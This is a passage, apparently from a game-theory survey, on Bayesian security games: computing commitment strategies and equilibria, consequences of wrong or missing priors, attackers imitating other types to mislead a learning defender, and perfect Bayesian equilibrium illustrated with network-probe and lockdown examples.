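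Signals also make the computation easier. The only variables are the joint probabilities, for each type, of each leader action and each recommended reply. With ten types and ten actions on each side, this gives one linear program with about a thousand variables. But the leader must be able to send each type its own signal, for example by learning the type after choosing an action or by posting signs at different entrances. A common signal for all types gains nothing. Signals also gain nothing in zero-sum games, where any information the defender reveals can only help the attacker.

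### When equilibrium is the easier target

The payoffs in many security problems have more structure than a general table. Li and colleagues use this structure in their catcher-evader games, in which a defender and several types of attacker divide limited resources among sites. Each type wants to avoid the defender, and the defender wants to meet the attackers. They prove that finding the best commitment is strongly NP-hard even if each type can attack only one site, so the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in the game are small. Finding the best commitment takes polynomial time when there is only one type and it can put all its resources on one site.

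For Nash equilibrium, they give an algorithm that starts with no defence and adds guarding time gradually, keeping both sides in equilibrium throughout. The game with the rare type A shows how this works:

1. With no guard, A strikes site 1 and B strikes site 2. Guarding time saves the defender 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 per unit at site 1 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 at site 2, so it goes to site 2.
2. When the guard covers site 2 half the time, B expects 2 × 0.5 = 1 there, the same as at the unguarded site 1. B moves about 1% of its strikes to site 1, which makes the defender indifferent between the sites too.
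3. The remaining time goes to both sites, with two units at site 1 for each unit at site 2, so that B stays indifferent. When the guard's time runs out, site 1 has a third of it and site 2 has two thirds.

With many types and sites, rearranging the attackers in the second step becomes a network-flow problem, like shipping goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost. Li and colleagues could prove only an exponential upper limit on the number of rounds, which includes a factor of 3¹⁰⁰ for ten types and ten sites. In their experiments, with up to 40 types and 40 sites, the number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the size of the game, and the time per round grew with about the cube of the size. They tested twenty randomly generated games of each size, so the results don't rule out difficult cases.

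The equilibria of these games are also interchangeable. If the defender plays its part of one equilibrium and the attacker plays its part of another, the result is still an equilibrium, so the defender doesn't have to guess which one the attacker will play.

No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, even for a simpler version with one attack per type. Conitzer (2026) poses this question in *Open problem* and notes that the usual order of difficulty seems to be reversed. Computing a commitment strategy is easy in ordinary two-player games and computing a Nash equilibrium is hard, but in Bayesian security games commitment is provably NP-hard, while the equilibrium algorithm seems fast.

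### Equilibria without randomising

In a pure equilibrium, every type has one definite action, so no player has to randomise between actions they consider equally good. In an ordinary two-player game, one can look for such an equilibrium by checking every pair of actions, but a Bayesian game usually has far too many pure policies to check this way. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a pure Bayes-Nash equilibrium exists is NP-hard, even with two players in symmetric positions and all combinations of types equally likely.

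Their proof turns any set-cover problem into a game. Suppose the question is whether k of the available sets include every item. Each player has k types, and every type can name either a set or an item. The payoffs are:

- for naming a set, 2 if the other player names an item in it, and otherwise 1
- for naming an item, 3 if the other player names a set without that item, and otherwise −3k

If k sets together include every item, each player can assign one of them to each type. A player who names an item then faces a set containing it with probability at least 1/k, so the expected payoff is at most (1/k)(−3k) + ((k − 1)/k) × 3 = −3/k. Naming a set gives 1, so neither player deviates. Conversely, Conitzer and Sandholm show that no type names an item in any pure equilibrium. The sets named by a player's k types must then include every item, because otherwise the other player could get 3 by naming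 a missing one. A pure equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the set-cover problem has a solution.

The types in this game do not affect the payoffs. They only let a player randomize privately, spreading its choices over k sets while each type makes a fixed choice. So the number of types can make the question hard even when players have no relevant private information.

The same paper shows that it is NP-hard to decide whether an ordinary two-player game has an equilibrium that gives a player at least a given payoff. An ordinary game is a Bayesian game with one type per player, so it is also NP-hard to decide whether a Bayesian game has an equilibrium that keeps the defender's losses below a given limit.

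Allowing a small error helps in some cases. In the set-cover game, a player who names a missing item gains 2, but payoffs range from −3k to 3. Once payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gain is about 0.007 when k is 100, and it shrinks as k grows. The proof therefore does not rule out a fast algorithm that allows a fixed error. Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2011), in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, showed that the difficulty of finding an approximate equilibrium depends on how the players' types are related. If the types can be correlated, finding a pure equilibrium with an error of 0.004 is NP-hard, even in games known to have an exact one.

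If all combinations of types are equally likely, they found an algorithm for any fixed error that takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential. It extends to any prior in which the players' types are independent. They also showed that doing much better would be difficult, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed error below 1/4 would also solve the hidden-clique problem, which asks for a small, fully connected group planted in a large random network. Researchers have long failed to find a fast method for that problem.

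### Approximate mixed equilibria

Finding a mixed equilibrium of a Bayesian game is PPAD-hard because ordinary two-player games are a special case. Researchers often use polymatrix games to study whether allowing a fixed error makes the task easier. In these games, many players each play separate two-player games against the others and add up their payoffs. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, a 2026 paper, credits Rubinstein with proving that the problem remains PPAD-hard for some small fixed error, even if each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others. Rubinstein also derived a similar result for two-player Bayesian games with a fixed number of actions.

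Equilibria can also be hard to compute in familiar economic games. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* that finding an approximate mixed Bayes-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in auctions where the highest bidder pays its own bid, bids come from a fixed list and the bidders' types may be correlated.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos obtained the best guarantee so far for two-player Bayesian games with two actions per type. Their polynomial-time algorithm, from October 2026, finds strategies from which no type can gain more than 0.191, with each type's interim payoff scaled to run from 0 to 1. The previous method gave 0.2. They treat each type as a separate player (the type-agent representation) and proceed as follows:

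1. Every type starts as undecided, and its probability of taking the first action could be anything from 0.191 to 0.809.
2. If one action is better for a type whatever the undecided types do within that range, the type settles on it and plays it with probability 0.809.
3. This may settle other types, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes.
4. Any types still undecided choose each action half the time.

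A settled type plays the worse action with probability 0.191, so it loses at most 0.191. An undecided type could prefer either action, depending on what the other undecided types do, so its two actions must be fairly close in value when they all play 50–50. If settled types play the worse action with probability q, they lose at most q, and an undecided type loses at most (1 − 2q)/(4(1 − q)). The two limits are equal when q = (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.191. If settled types always played their better action, they would lose nothing, but the limit for undecided types would rise to 0.25.

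The remaining gap is wide. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos cite a proof that errors below about 0.088 are PPAD-hard to achieve in two-action polymatrix games. That figure does not automatically carry over to two-player Bayesian games, where two types of the same player never play each other. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture concerns a different relaxation. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of it. The conjecture implies that, for some fixed error, finding an approximate equilibrium stays PPAD-hard in certain polymatrix games even if a small fraction of the players may ignore the equilibrium conditions. It does not change the 0.191 or 0.088 figures.

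An error of 0.191 is also large for a defender. The algorithm applies to the original zero-sum game with types A and B because each player has two actions. No player's better action is certain at the start, so the algorithm doesn't fix anyone's action and has everyone choose each site half the time. This meets the guarantee, since A could gain 0.75 by switching sites, or 0.1875 of the payoff scale of 4. But a guard who plays this way against attackers who respond well loses 1.5 on average, compared with 1.2 in the exact equilibrium that the linear program finds.

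## When the defender's probabilities over types are wrong or missing

Every equilibrium so far requires the defender to know how likely each attacker type is. In the two-site game, types A and B are equally likely, and the defender guards site 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 1.2 on average. Suppose the defender wrongly believes that A appears only a quarter of the time. It then guards site 1 with probability 1/3 and expects to lose about 1.17. Against this defence, A strikes site 1 and expects to gain 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, while B expects to gain 2/3. Because the two types are actually equally likely, the defender loses 1.67 on average.

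Many errors in the defender's probabilities do no harm. The defender's equilibrium strategy is 0.8 for any probability of A above 1/3, so a defender who puts that probability at 40% when it is really 90% does as well as one who knows the true value. An error matters here only if the estimate and the true probability are on opposite sides of 1/3.

The loss of 1.67 also requires an attacker who knows, or can observe, that the guard is at site 1 only a third of the time. If the attacker assumes that the defender has the right probabilities, it plays its usual equilibrium policy. Both posts are then equally good for the defender, so even the mistaken defender loses only 1.2. Harsanyi's paper has a section on exploiting an opponent's erroneous beliefs, which an attacker can do only if it knows what the errors are.

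### The case for and against a common prior

The common prior assumption rules out such errors because it gives both sides the same table of probabilities. Harsanyi called the players' beliefs consistent if a single table could have produced all of them. The earlier example with the informant shows how demanding this requirement is. The defender's odds that the attacker is a specialist are 15 to 10 after a warning and 5 to 70 without one, so a warning multiplies them by 21. To be consistent, a specialist's odds that the defender has been warned must also be 21 times an opportunist's. They are, at 15 to 5 for the specialist and 10 to 70 for the opportunist.

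Suppose the attacker thinks the informant is a fraud whose warnings are unrelated to the attacker's type. Both types of attacker then assign the same odds to a warning, so the factor between their odds is 1. If the defender still trusts the informant, no single probability table matches both sides' beliefs.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, Harsanyi argued for using a consistent model unless there are special reasons not to. He held that apparent differences in priors usually come from information the model leaves out. For example, the attacker may distrust an informant because it once caught him lying. If the modeller adds that experience to the attacker's type, the inconsistency may disappear. Harsanyi also showed that his theory extends to games where the inconsistency remains.

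The main objection to a common prior is that many conflicts don't begin with a random draw of the players' types. Battigalli (2003), in *Rationalizability in infinite, dynamic games with incomplete information*, accepts a common prior when chance draws the players from a population whose make-up everyone knows. For example, a shop and a shoplifter might both know the local crime figures. But if the players start out with their beliefs, he regards the prior as only a convenient way to write those beliefs down, and finds it much harder to accept that everyone shares it. An attacker and a defender have even less reason to agree, since each tries to hide its evidence from the other.

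Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both from the individual's choices. He also considered an argument against common priors based on public disagreement. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot openly disagree about the probability of an event, even if they started with different information, but apparently rational people do so all the time.

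Analysis is still possible without the common prior assumption. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting the claim that "anything can happen" once it is dropped.

### What an equilibrium means without a common prior

The definition of a Bayes-Nash equilibrium uses only what each type believes about the others, so it still applies when those beliefs don't come from a single joint distribution over types. But this changes how the equilibrium should be interpreted. Battigalli points out that the players still predict each other's policies correctly but may be wrong about how often each action will occur.

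For example, when the defender gives A a probability of 1/4, A always strikes site 1 and B strikes it 2/9 of the time in the equilibrium of the game the defender believes it is playing. The defender is right about both policies, but it expects 42% of strikes to hit site 1, and 61% actually do.

A defender who keeps good records will notice this and revise its probabilities. One who seldom finds out where the strikes landed may not, but it also has no way to learn the attacker's policies, so the usual reason for expecting it to predict them correctly no longer applies. Experience doesn't justify that expectation either if the same attacker returns every time. If that attacker is A, the two sides can learn at most the equilibrium of the game against A alone, in which A strikes site 1 with probability 20% instead of 60%.

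*Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where the attacker and defender perceive different games. The attacker is unsure how a computer system is configured. The defender knows both the configuration and the probabilities of the attacker's possible perceptions of it. In a hyper Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best reply in the game it believes it is playing, and neither side sees the other do anything unexpected. The attacker therefore never discovers that the defender knows more than it does.

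Zhang and colleagues also let the defender be slightly wrong about the probabilities. They prove that the defender's equilibrium strategy doesn't change if the errors, summed over all the attacker's types, stay below a positive limit that depends on the payoffs. Similarly, in the two-site game, 0.8 remains the right defence until the believed probability of A falls to 1/3. The limit need not be large, and a defender close to a threshold can tolerate almost no error.

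### Small differences in beliefs about beliefs

Even if the defender has the right probabilities, it may be wrong about what the attacker thinks the defender believes, or about some higher level in Harsanyi's regress. Even errors far up the regress can determine the outcome, as Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) showed in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*.

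In an example from Ariel Rubinstein, two allied armies can each attack or hold back. An army that holds back gets 0. If the target is worth 0.4, a joint attack gives each army 0.4, while an army that attacks alone gets −0.6. When all this is common knowledge, there is one equilibrium in which both attack and another in which both hold back.

Now suppose the value was equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only army 1 learns which. If it is 0.4, army 1's equipment automatically sends a message to army 2, whose equipment automatically replies, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The armies can then reason as follows:

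1. If the value is −0.4, army 1 holds back, because attacking never pays.
2. If army 2 has received nothing, it thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the value is −0.4, so it holds back too.
3. If army 1 knows the value is 0.4 but has had no reply, it thinks there is a 2/3 chance that army 2 received nothing. Attacking would give it at most 2/3 × (−0.6) + 1/3 × 0.4 = −0.27, so it holds back.
4. The same calculation applies after any number of messages, so nobody ever attacks.

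If the alternative value is 1.2 instead of −0.4, attacking is always the better choice when that value occurs, and the same kind of reasoning now favors attack. If army 1 has had no reply, it expects at least 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × (−0.6) = 0.07 from attacking. Both armies attack, however many messages arrive. After fifty messages in either version, both armies know that the value is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on for about fifty levels. Yet the only reasonable action is to hold back when the alternative value is −0.4 and to attack when it is 1.2.

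Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this happens in general. If an action is rationalizable for some type in a finite model (a best reply to some reasonable belief), there are other beliefs, almost identical to that type's up to any chosen level, for which it is the only rationalizable action. An analyst who knows only finitely many levels of belief therefore cannot rely on a prediction unless it holds for every rationalizable strategy. Choosing an equilibrium, or a special kind of equilibrium, adds no predictions that are robust in this sense. Assuming a common prior does not help, because both versions of the message game have one.

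The theorem requires a set of possible payoffs rich enough that every action is the best choice under some of them, whatever the others do. Penta (2013) objects that this is often unnecessarily demanding, because in many settings the players have some common knowledge about payoffs. The result also depends on what counts as a small change. In the message game, the alternative value had a probability of 1/2 before anyone learned anything. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that a different standard is appropriate when there really is such an earlier stage and its probabilities are known. If the altered model must also have similar prior probabilities, the version in which everyone attacks no longer counts as a small change.

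For a defender, the result undermines predictions of the attacker's behaviour more than guarantees about losses. If A and B are equally likely, guarding site 1 with probability 0.8 limits the average loss to 1.2, whatever the attacker thinks the defender believes. This guarantee comes from the zero-sum payoffs. In other games, a defender may have to rely on such predictions.

### Deleting strategies that no reasonable belief supports

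In *Interactive epistemology in games with payoff uncertainty*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2007) have the analyst write down only the restrictions on beliefs that seem justified, such as "type A is more likely than type B", instead of specifying every level of belief. The analyst assumes that everyone is certain of these restrictions, then deletes each pair of a type and a strategy if the strategy is not a best reply for that type under any belief that satisfies them. In the next round, beliefs must also give zero probability to the deleted pairs, and the process repeats until no more pairs can be deleted. Battigalli and Siniscalchi call the result Δ-rationalizability, where Δ stands for the restrictions.

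The lock example shows how this can work without an exact prior. An unrestricted attacker values site 1 at 4 and site 2 at 1, and a restricted attacker can reach only site 2. Suppose everyone is certain only that the defender puts the chance of a restricted attacker above 80%.

1. A guard at site 2 saves more than 0.8 on average, because restricted attackers always go there. A guard at site 1 saves less than 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, even if every unrestricted attacker goes there. This eliminates guarding site 1.
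2. An unrestricted attacker can work this out, so striking site 2 is no longer a best reply for it, and it strikes site 1.

Two rounds are enough to determine what everyone does. Without restrictions, however, the procedure deletes nothing in the game with types A and B, because each type would strike either site under some belief about the guard, and the defender would guard either site under some belief about the strikes.

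The method's predictions can therefore be weak, but they don't depend on hidden assumptions about beliefs. Battigalli reports that, without restrictions, the surviving outcomes are exactly those that some Bayes-Nash equilibrium could produce under some model of the players' beliefs.

The procedure has a weak and a strong version for games with several moves. The strong version assumes that a player who sees an unexpected move will look for a rational explanation of it. In an example from Battigalli and Siniscalchi, one of three types would never rationally make a certain move, so a player who sees the move rules out that type and replies to the other two. The weak version lets the player attribute the move to that type anyway. The strong version makes additional predictions, but if the set of conceivable payoffs is large enough, they disappear under even slight uncertainty about payoffs.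 The strong version then gives only what the weak version gives when payoffs are known.

### A defence that needs no prior

A defender who doesn't know how likely A and B are can choose the defence that minimizes the worst expected loss. In the two-site game, this means guarding site 1 with probability 2/3. A's best strike is then on site 1, with an expected payoff of 4 × 1/3 = 4/3. B's best strike is on site 2, with an expected payoff of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. The defender therefore loses at most 4/3 on average against either type or any mixture of the two.

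These strategies form a robust, or prior-free, equilibrium, which is calculated without probabilities over types. Each type of attacker replies optimally to the defence, and the defender minimises its loss against whichever type would hurt it most. Since A strikes site 1 and B strikes site 2, the defender loses 4(1 − p) against A and 2p against B. It minimises the larger loss by making the two equal, at p = 2/3.

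4/3 is also the defender's equilibrium loss at the worst prior, in which A has a probability of 1/3. The equilibrium loss cannot exceed 4/3, because guarding site 1 with probability 2/3 keeps the loss to at most 4/3 under any prior. When A's probability is 1/3, the defender cannot do better, because its loss is 1/3 × 4(1 − p) + 2/3 × 2p = 4/3 for any p between 1/3 and 0.8, and higher outside that range. The minimax theorem explains why the two figures agree. The defender is in effect playing a zero-sum game against an opponent who chooses both the attacker's type and the site, and the value of that game is 4/3.

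| True probability of A | Loss if the defender knows it | Loss with the prior-free defence | Loss if the defender believes it is 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3/4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

When the types are equally likely, caution raises the defender's expected loss by 0.13 per attack and protects against an error that would raise it by 0.47. But if the attacker is always type B, the cautious defender loses twice as much as it needs to.

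Knowing a range for A's probability may not lower the loss that the defender can guarantee. If the range is 1/4 to 1/2, the defender still cannot guarantee a loss below 4/3, because the range includes 1/3. If the range is 0.4 to 0.7, the defender can guarantee a loss of at most 1.28 by guarding site 1 with probability 0.8.

The guarantee also depends on which types the defender lists. If the defender adds an unlikely type that values site 1 at 10 and site 2 at 1, the cautious defence rises to 5/6 and the guaranteed limit to 1.67. A prior would let the defender give this type little weight, but a worst-case calculation ignores how likely each type is.

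### An attacker who misleads a learning defender

A defender without a prior can try to learn from past attacks. Researchers have designed algorithms in which the defender tries a series of defences and infers the attacker's payoffs from the response to each. Gan and colleagues showed that an attacker can defeat these algorithms by behaving like a different type.

In the earlier game, one site is worth 3 to the attacker and the other is worth 1. A defender who knows these values guards the more valuable site three quarters of the time. With ties broken in the defender's favour, the attacker gains 0.75 on average and the defender loses 0.25. If the attacker instead acts as though both sites were worth 1 to it, the defender learns to split its time evenly. The attacker then strikes the more valuable site, which is unguarded half the time, and gains 1.5 on average, while the defender loses 0.5.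 The defender cannot detect the deception, because an attacker who really valued the sites equally could behave the same way.

If the attacker can imitate any type, an optimal strategy is always to make the defender learn the cautious maximin strategy, which the defender could have computed without learning. Gan and colleagues ignore losses during the learning period and assume that the attacker keeps imitating the same type afterwards, even when a different attack would give it a higher payoff.

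In the game with types A and B, a defender who trusts what it learns about the attacker's type can lose more than one who relies on the correct prior alone. If A passes for B, the defender guards site 1 only a third of the time. B would be equally willing to strike either site, so A can strike site 1 without revealing its type, for an expected payoff of 2.67. If B passes for A, it can strike site 2 for an expected payoff of 1.6. The defender's average loss is then 2.13, compared with 1.2 when it uses only the prior.

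The deception works because the type the attacker imitates is indifferent between the sites, so the defender can prevent it by breaking the tie. In the example from Gan and colleagues, suppose the defender guards the less valuable site only 49% of the time against an attacker who seems to value both equally. An attacker who keeps imitating that type must then strike the less valuable site, which gives it 0.51 instead of the 0.75 it would get by behaving honestly.

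Gan and colleagues generalise this by having the defender commit to a policy, a rule that assigns a defence to each type the attacker might appear to be. To score a policy, they first shift all payoffs so that none is negative. For each attacker type, they then divide the defender's payoff under the policy by what it would get from an honest attacker of that type. The policy's score is the lowest of these ratios. The worst-case payoff alone would be a poor measure, because no policy can beat the maximin strategy against an attacker whose interests are exactly opposed to the defender's.

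For a finite list of types, their algorithm finds the policy with the highest score in polynomial time. It starts with the types that an informed defender would do best against, and sets each defence so that no earlier type gains by imitating a later one. Under the resulting policy, every type does best by behaving honestly. The guarantee is only that no other policy has a higher score, and the score itself may be well below 1. (In general leader-follower games, finding the best policy is NP-hard.)

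If the list of types is infinite or completely unknown, the defender can use a heuristic. The defender plays the defence that seems best for the apparent type, but when several sites are equally attractive to that type, it steers the attacker towards one of them at random. If one site is better for the defender than another by u, the defender chooses it with a probability e^(φu) times as high, where φ is a number the defender sets. In the example with values 3 and 1, if the attacker pretends to value the sites equally, the defender would steer it to each site half the time. The attacker would gain 1 on average, which is less than 1.5 but more than the 0.75 it gets by being honest.

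The heuristic has no proven guarantee. In simulations with 50 sites, 10 guards and 100 types, it usually did better than ignoring manipulation but worse than the best policy, as long as the list of types included one whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's. Without such a type, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. All the tests used finite lists because Gan and colleagues could not compute the attacker's best deception against the heuristic when the list was infinite.

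### Learning the attacker's type during play

A defender may also try to learn while the attacks that matter are under way. Pricing theory suggests that this won't help. If a seller deals repeatedly with a buyer whose valuation never changes, and the buyer is as patient as the seller, no adaptive rule earns more than charging the best fixed price every time, because the buyer will turn down good offers early on to get lower prices later.

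Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, find that pricing is an exception. They study a leader who commits to a rule for reacting to the follower's past choices. The follower knows the rule, keeps the same type throughout and maximises its total payoff.

In their two-site security game, the defender gains 1 whenever the guard is at the site under attack. If the site is unguarded, the attacker gains 1 at its favourite site and 0.5 at the other. Each site is equally likely to be the favourite. In a single round, the defender expects 0.5. With two rounds, it can guard each site with equal probability in the first, then guard the site that was attacked with probability 0.625 in the second. An attacker that strikes its favourite site both times expects 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875. An attacker that strikes the other site first to mislead the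 defender, then its favourite, expects 0.25 + 0.625, which is also 0.875. The attacker therefore has no reason to hide its preference, and the defender's average rises to about 0.56 per round.

A defender who knew the attacker's favourite target would guard it with probability 2/3. If the defender did this in the second round based on what it saw in the first, the attacker would gain by misleading it in the first round. The defender therefore has to act on only part of what it learns. With more rounds it can use more of that information, and its average reaches 0.588 with five rounds.

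Albert and colleagues prove that learning helps, given enough rounds, whenever two conditions hold at the best fixed strategy: some group of types responds differently from all the others, and the leader has a better strategy for that group alone. In games with randomly drawn follower payoffs, these conditions are less likely to fail as the number of types grows. With five actions per side, they held in 40 of 100 random games with two types and in 71 of 100 with five types.

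The optimal rule is NP-hard to find, and its length grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In tests with two types, ten leader actions and five follower actions, the exact method took about an hour for four rounds and found no solution within three hours for five. A simpler rule, which learns only in the first three rounds and then settles on a fixed strategy, took about 75 minutes for seven rounds.

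These gains require a prior over the types, since the defender maximises its average payoff across them. Albert and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on leaders who maximise their worst-case payoff, for whom learning is generally ineffective. The defender must also be able to commit to using what it learns only as the rule allows. Otherwise the attacker will expect it to fully exploit every disclosure and will again have a reason to hide its type.

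## Games with several moves: beliefs and perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Many defenders cannot commit in advance to how they will use what they learn. They see the attacker's move, revise their beliefs and then do whatever seems best. A sensible attacker takes this into account when choosing its move.

In a game with several moves, the attacker's policy depends on both its type and what it has observed. We write σ(a given t, h) for the probability that an attacker of type t takes action a after the history h, the record of everything it has observed so far. For example, a burglar's policy might be to try the door, then break in if no alarm sounds and leave if one does. The defender's strategy gives an action for every history the defender can observe.

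If both sides observe the same history, the defender can use the attacker's policy to update its beliefs. Let b(t) be the probability it gives to type t before the attacker takes action a. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability

b′(t) = b(t) × σ(a given t, h) / Σ b(s) × σ(a given s, h)

where the sum runs over every type s. An action that all types take equally often leaves the belief unchanged, and an action that only one type takes reveals the type. If no type would take the action, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. Much of the theory of these games is about what a player should believe in that case.

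### Empty threats

Suppose an attacker can probe a computer network or stay away. The defender sees a probe but not who sent it, and can either ignore it or lock the network down. One attacker in five is serious and the others are casual. Their payoffs are:

| | Serious attacker | Casual attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Probes, and the defender ignores it | 3 | 1 |
| Probes, and the defender locks down | −1 | −1 |

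The defender loses 3 if it ignores a serious attacker and nothing if it ignores a casual one. It loses 4 if it locks down, because a lockdown stops so much ordinary business.

Suppose the defender threatens to lock down after any probe. If the attackers believe this, both types stay away, because staying away gives them 0 and probing gives them −1. The defender then loses nothing, so it cannot do better either. These strategies are a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, but the threat is not credible, because if a probe did arrive, the defender would lose 4 by locking down and at most 3 by ignoring it.

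The definition of Bayes-Nash equilibrium allows this because it compares payoffs averaged over the whole game. A response to something that never happens adds nothing to the average, however bad the response would be. (An automatic lockdown that the defender could not override would make the threat believable, but then the defender would be committing first.)

Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 2* that non-credible threats support many of the Nash equilibria in games with several moves. The simplest remedy is backward induction, which works from the last move back to the first, but it requires players to know everything that has happened so far. Subgame perfection, which applies more widely, requires the strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played as a separate game. But as Manea (2010) points out in *14.126 Game Theory*, when types are private, the only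 such part is usually the whole game. Here, the moves after a probe can't be treated as a separate game because the defender doesn't know which type of attacker sent it. To work out what the defender should do, we therefore need to specify its beliefs about the attacker's type.

### Strategies together with beliefs

An assessment is a pair (σ, μ), where σ contains every player's strategy and μ contains a probability for each position in each information set. After a probe, the defender's information set has two positions, one where a serious attacker has probed and one where a casual attacker has. The defender's belief is the pair of probabilities it assigns to these positions.

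At an information set I, player i expects

Uᵢ(σ, μ given I) = Σ μ(h) × Uᵢ(σ given h)

where the sum runs over the positions h in I, and Uᵢ(σ given h) is the player's expected payoff if play continues from h according to σ. An assessment is sequentially rational if no player can raise this figure at any of its information sets by changing its strategy from that point on. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made this a requirement for every information set, including those that play never reaches.

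A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a sequentially rational assessment whose beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. If play reaches I with positive probability, μ(h) must equal the probability of reaching h divided by the probability of reaching I.

This eliminates the empty threat. If the defender believes that a probe comes from a serious attacker with probability q, it loses 3q on average by ignoring the probe, which is at most 3. It would lose 4 by locking down, so ignoring the probe is better whatever the defender believes. In the only perfect Bayesian equilibrium, both types probe and the defender ignores the probe, losing 0.6 on average.

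### Probes meant to cause a lockdown

Now suppose a lockdown lowers the defender's payoff by only 1, and the attackers are different too. A serious attacker always probes. A casual attacker wants to cause disruption, so it gets 1 if its probe causes a lockdown, −1 if the defender ignores the probe, and 0 if it stays away.

The casual attacker cannot have a fixed choice in equilibrium. If it always probed, only one probe in five would be serious. Ignoring a probe would cost 0.6 on average, so the defender would ignore them all and the casual attacker would do better to stay away. If it never probed, every probe would be serious and the defender would always lock down, so the casual attacker would want to probe after all. The equilibrium probabilities follow in three steps:

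1. The defender is willing to randomise only if ignoring a probe costs the same as a lockdown. This means 3q = 1, so its belief that a probe is serious must be q = 1/3.
2. If the casual attacker probes with probability c, Bayes' rule gives q = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8c). This equals 1/3 when c = 1/2.
3. If the defender locks down with probability d, the casual attacker expects d − (1 − d) = 2d − 1 from probing. It is willing to randomise only if this is 0, so d = 1/2.

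Out of 100 attackers, 20 serious ones and 40 casual ones send probes. A probe therefore raises the defender's belief that the attacker is serious from 1/5 to 1/3. The defender locks down after half of the probes.

The defender loses 1 on average from each probe, whether or not it locks down, so its expected loss is 0.6 per attacker. A defender who could recognise the types would lock down only against serious attackers. Casual ones would then stay away, and the loss would be 0.2. The casual attackers triple the defender's loss, although they gain nothing on average.

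The result depends on how common serious attackers are. If their share r is below 1/3, there are two casual probes for every serious one, and the defender loses 3r. If r is above 1/3, all the casual attackers probe and the defender locks down every time.

If the defender could commit to locking down after 49% of probes, a casual attacker would expect a payoff of −0.02 and stay away, and the defender's loss would fall to about 0.40.

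### A belief about a probe that never happens

Serious attackers always probe in this version, so the game reaches the defender's information set and Bayes' rule settles what the defender believes. That changes if we bring back the attackers from the first table, who both want to avoid a lockdown, and keep the lockdown's cost at 1. The game then has three kinds of equilibrium:

| Who probes | Belief that a probe is serious | Chance of a lockdown after a probe | Defender's loss |
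|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 1/5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| All serious attackers and half the casual ones | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| Nobody | at least 1/3 | at least 3/4 | 0 |

If everybody probes, the defender learns nothing from a probe. Its belief stays at 1/5, and it ignores the probe because the expected loss from doing so is 0.6, compared with 1 from a lockdown. If nobody probes, Bayes' rule does not restrict what the defender believes after a probe, so it may hold any belief. If it believes that an unexpected probe is probably serious, a lockdown is its best response, and the threat of one keeps everybody from probing. This threat is sequentially rational, unlike the threat to take a loss of 4.

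The defender's loss therefore depends on how it would interpret a probe that never happens in equilibrium. A serious attacker would gain from probing whenever the chance of a lockdown was below 3/4, but a casual one only if it was below 1/2. The serious attacker has more reason to probe, so the defender might reasonably suspect that a prober is serious. But an unexpected probe could also be a mistake. If both types make mistakes equally often, the defender should still put the chance of a serious attacker at 1/5 and ignore the probe, so the equilibrium no longer holds.

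Other equilibria rest on beliefs that are harder to defend. Manea discusses the "beer-or-quiche" game of Cho and Kreps, in which a bully sees a stranger order breakfast and decides whether to start a fight. With probability 0.9, the stranger is surly and prefers beer. Otherwise, the stranger is wimpy and prefers quiche. Getting the preferred breakfast adds 1 to the stranger's payoff, and a fight subtracts 2. The bully wants to fight only the wimpy type.

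In one equilibrium everybody orders quiche, because the bully would believe that anyone who ordered beer was wimpy with probability at least 1/2, and would fight at least half the time. Only a surly stranger could gain by ordering beer, since a wimpy one already gets its best result, quiche without a fight.

### Rules for beliefs after a surprise

Theorists have proposed several rules that limit what players may believe at information sets the strategies never reach. The weakest approach has no such rule. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) calls the result a weak sequential equilibrium, in which Bayes' rule restricts beliefs only at information sets the strategies do reach.

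*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) shows how odd the results can be. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a seller who doesn't know which it is chooses a test for it. The buyer sees which test the seller chose and its result. Buying gives the buyer 1 if the product is good and −2 if it is bad, and the seller always wants a sale.

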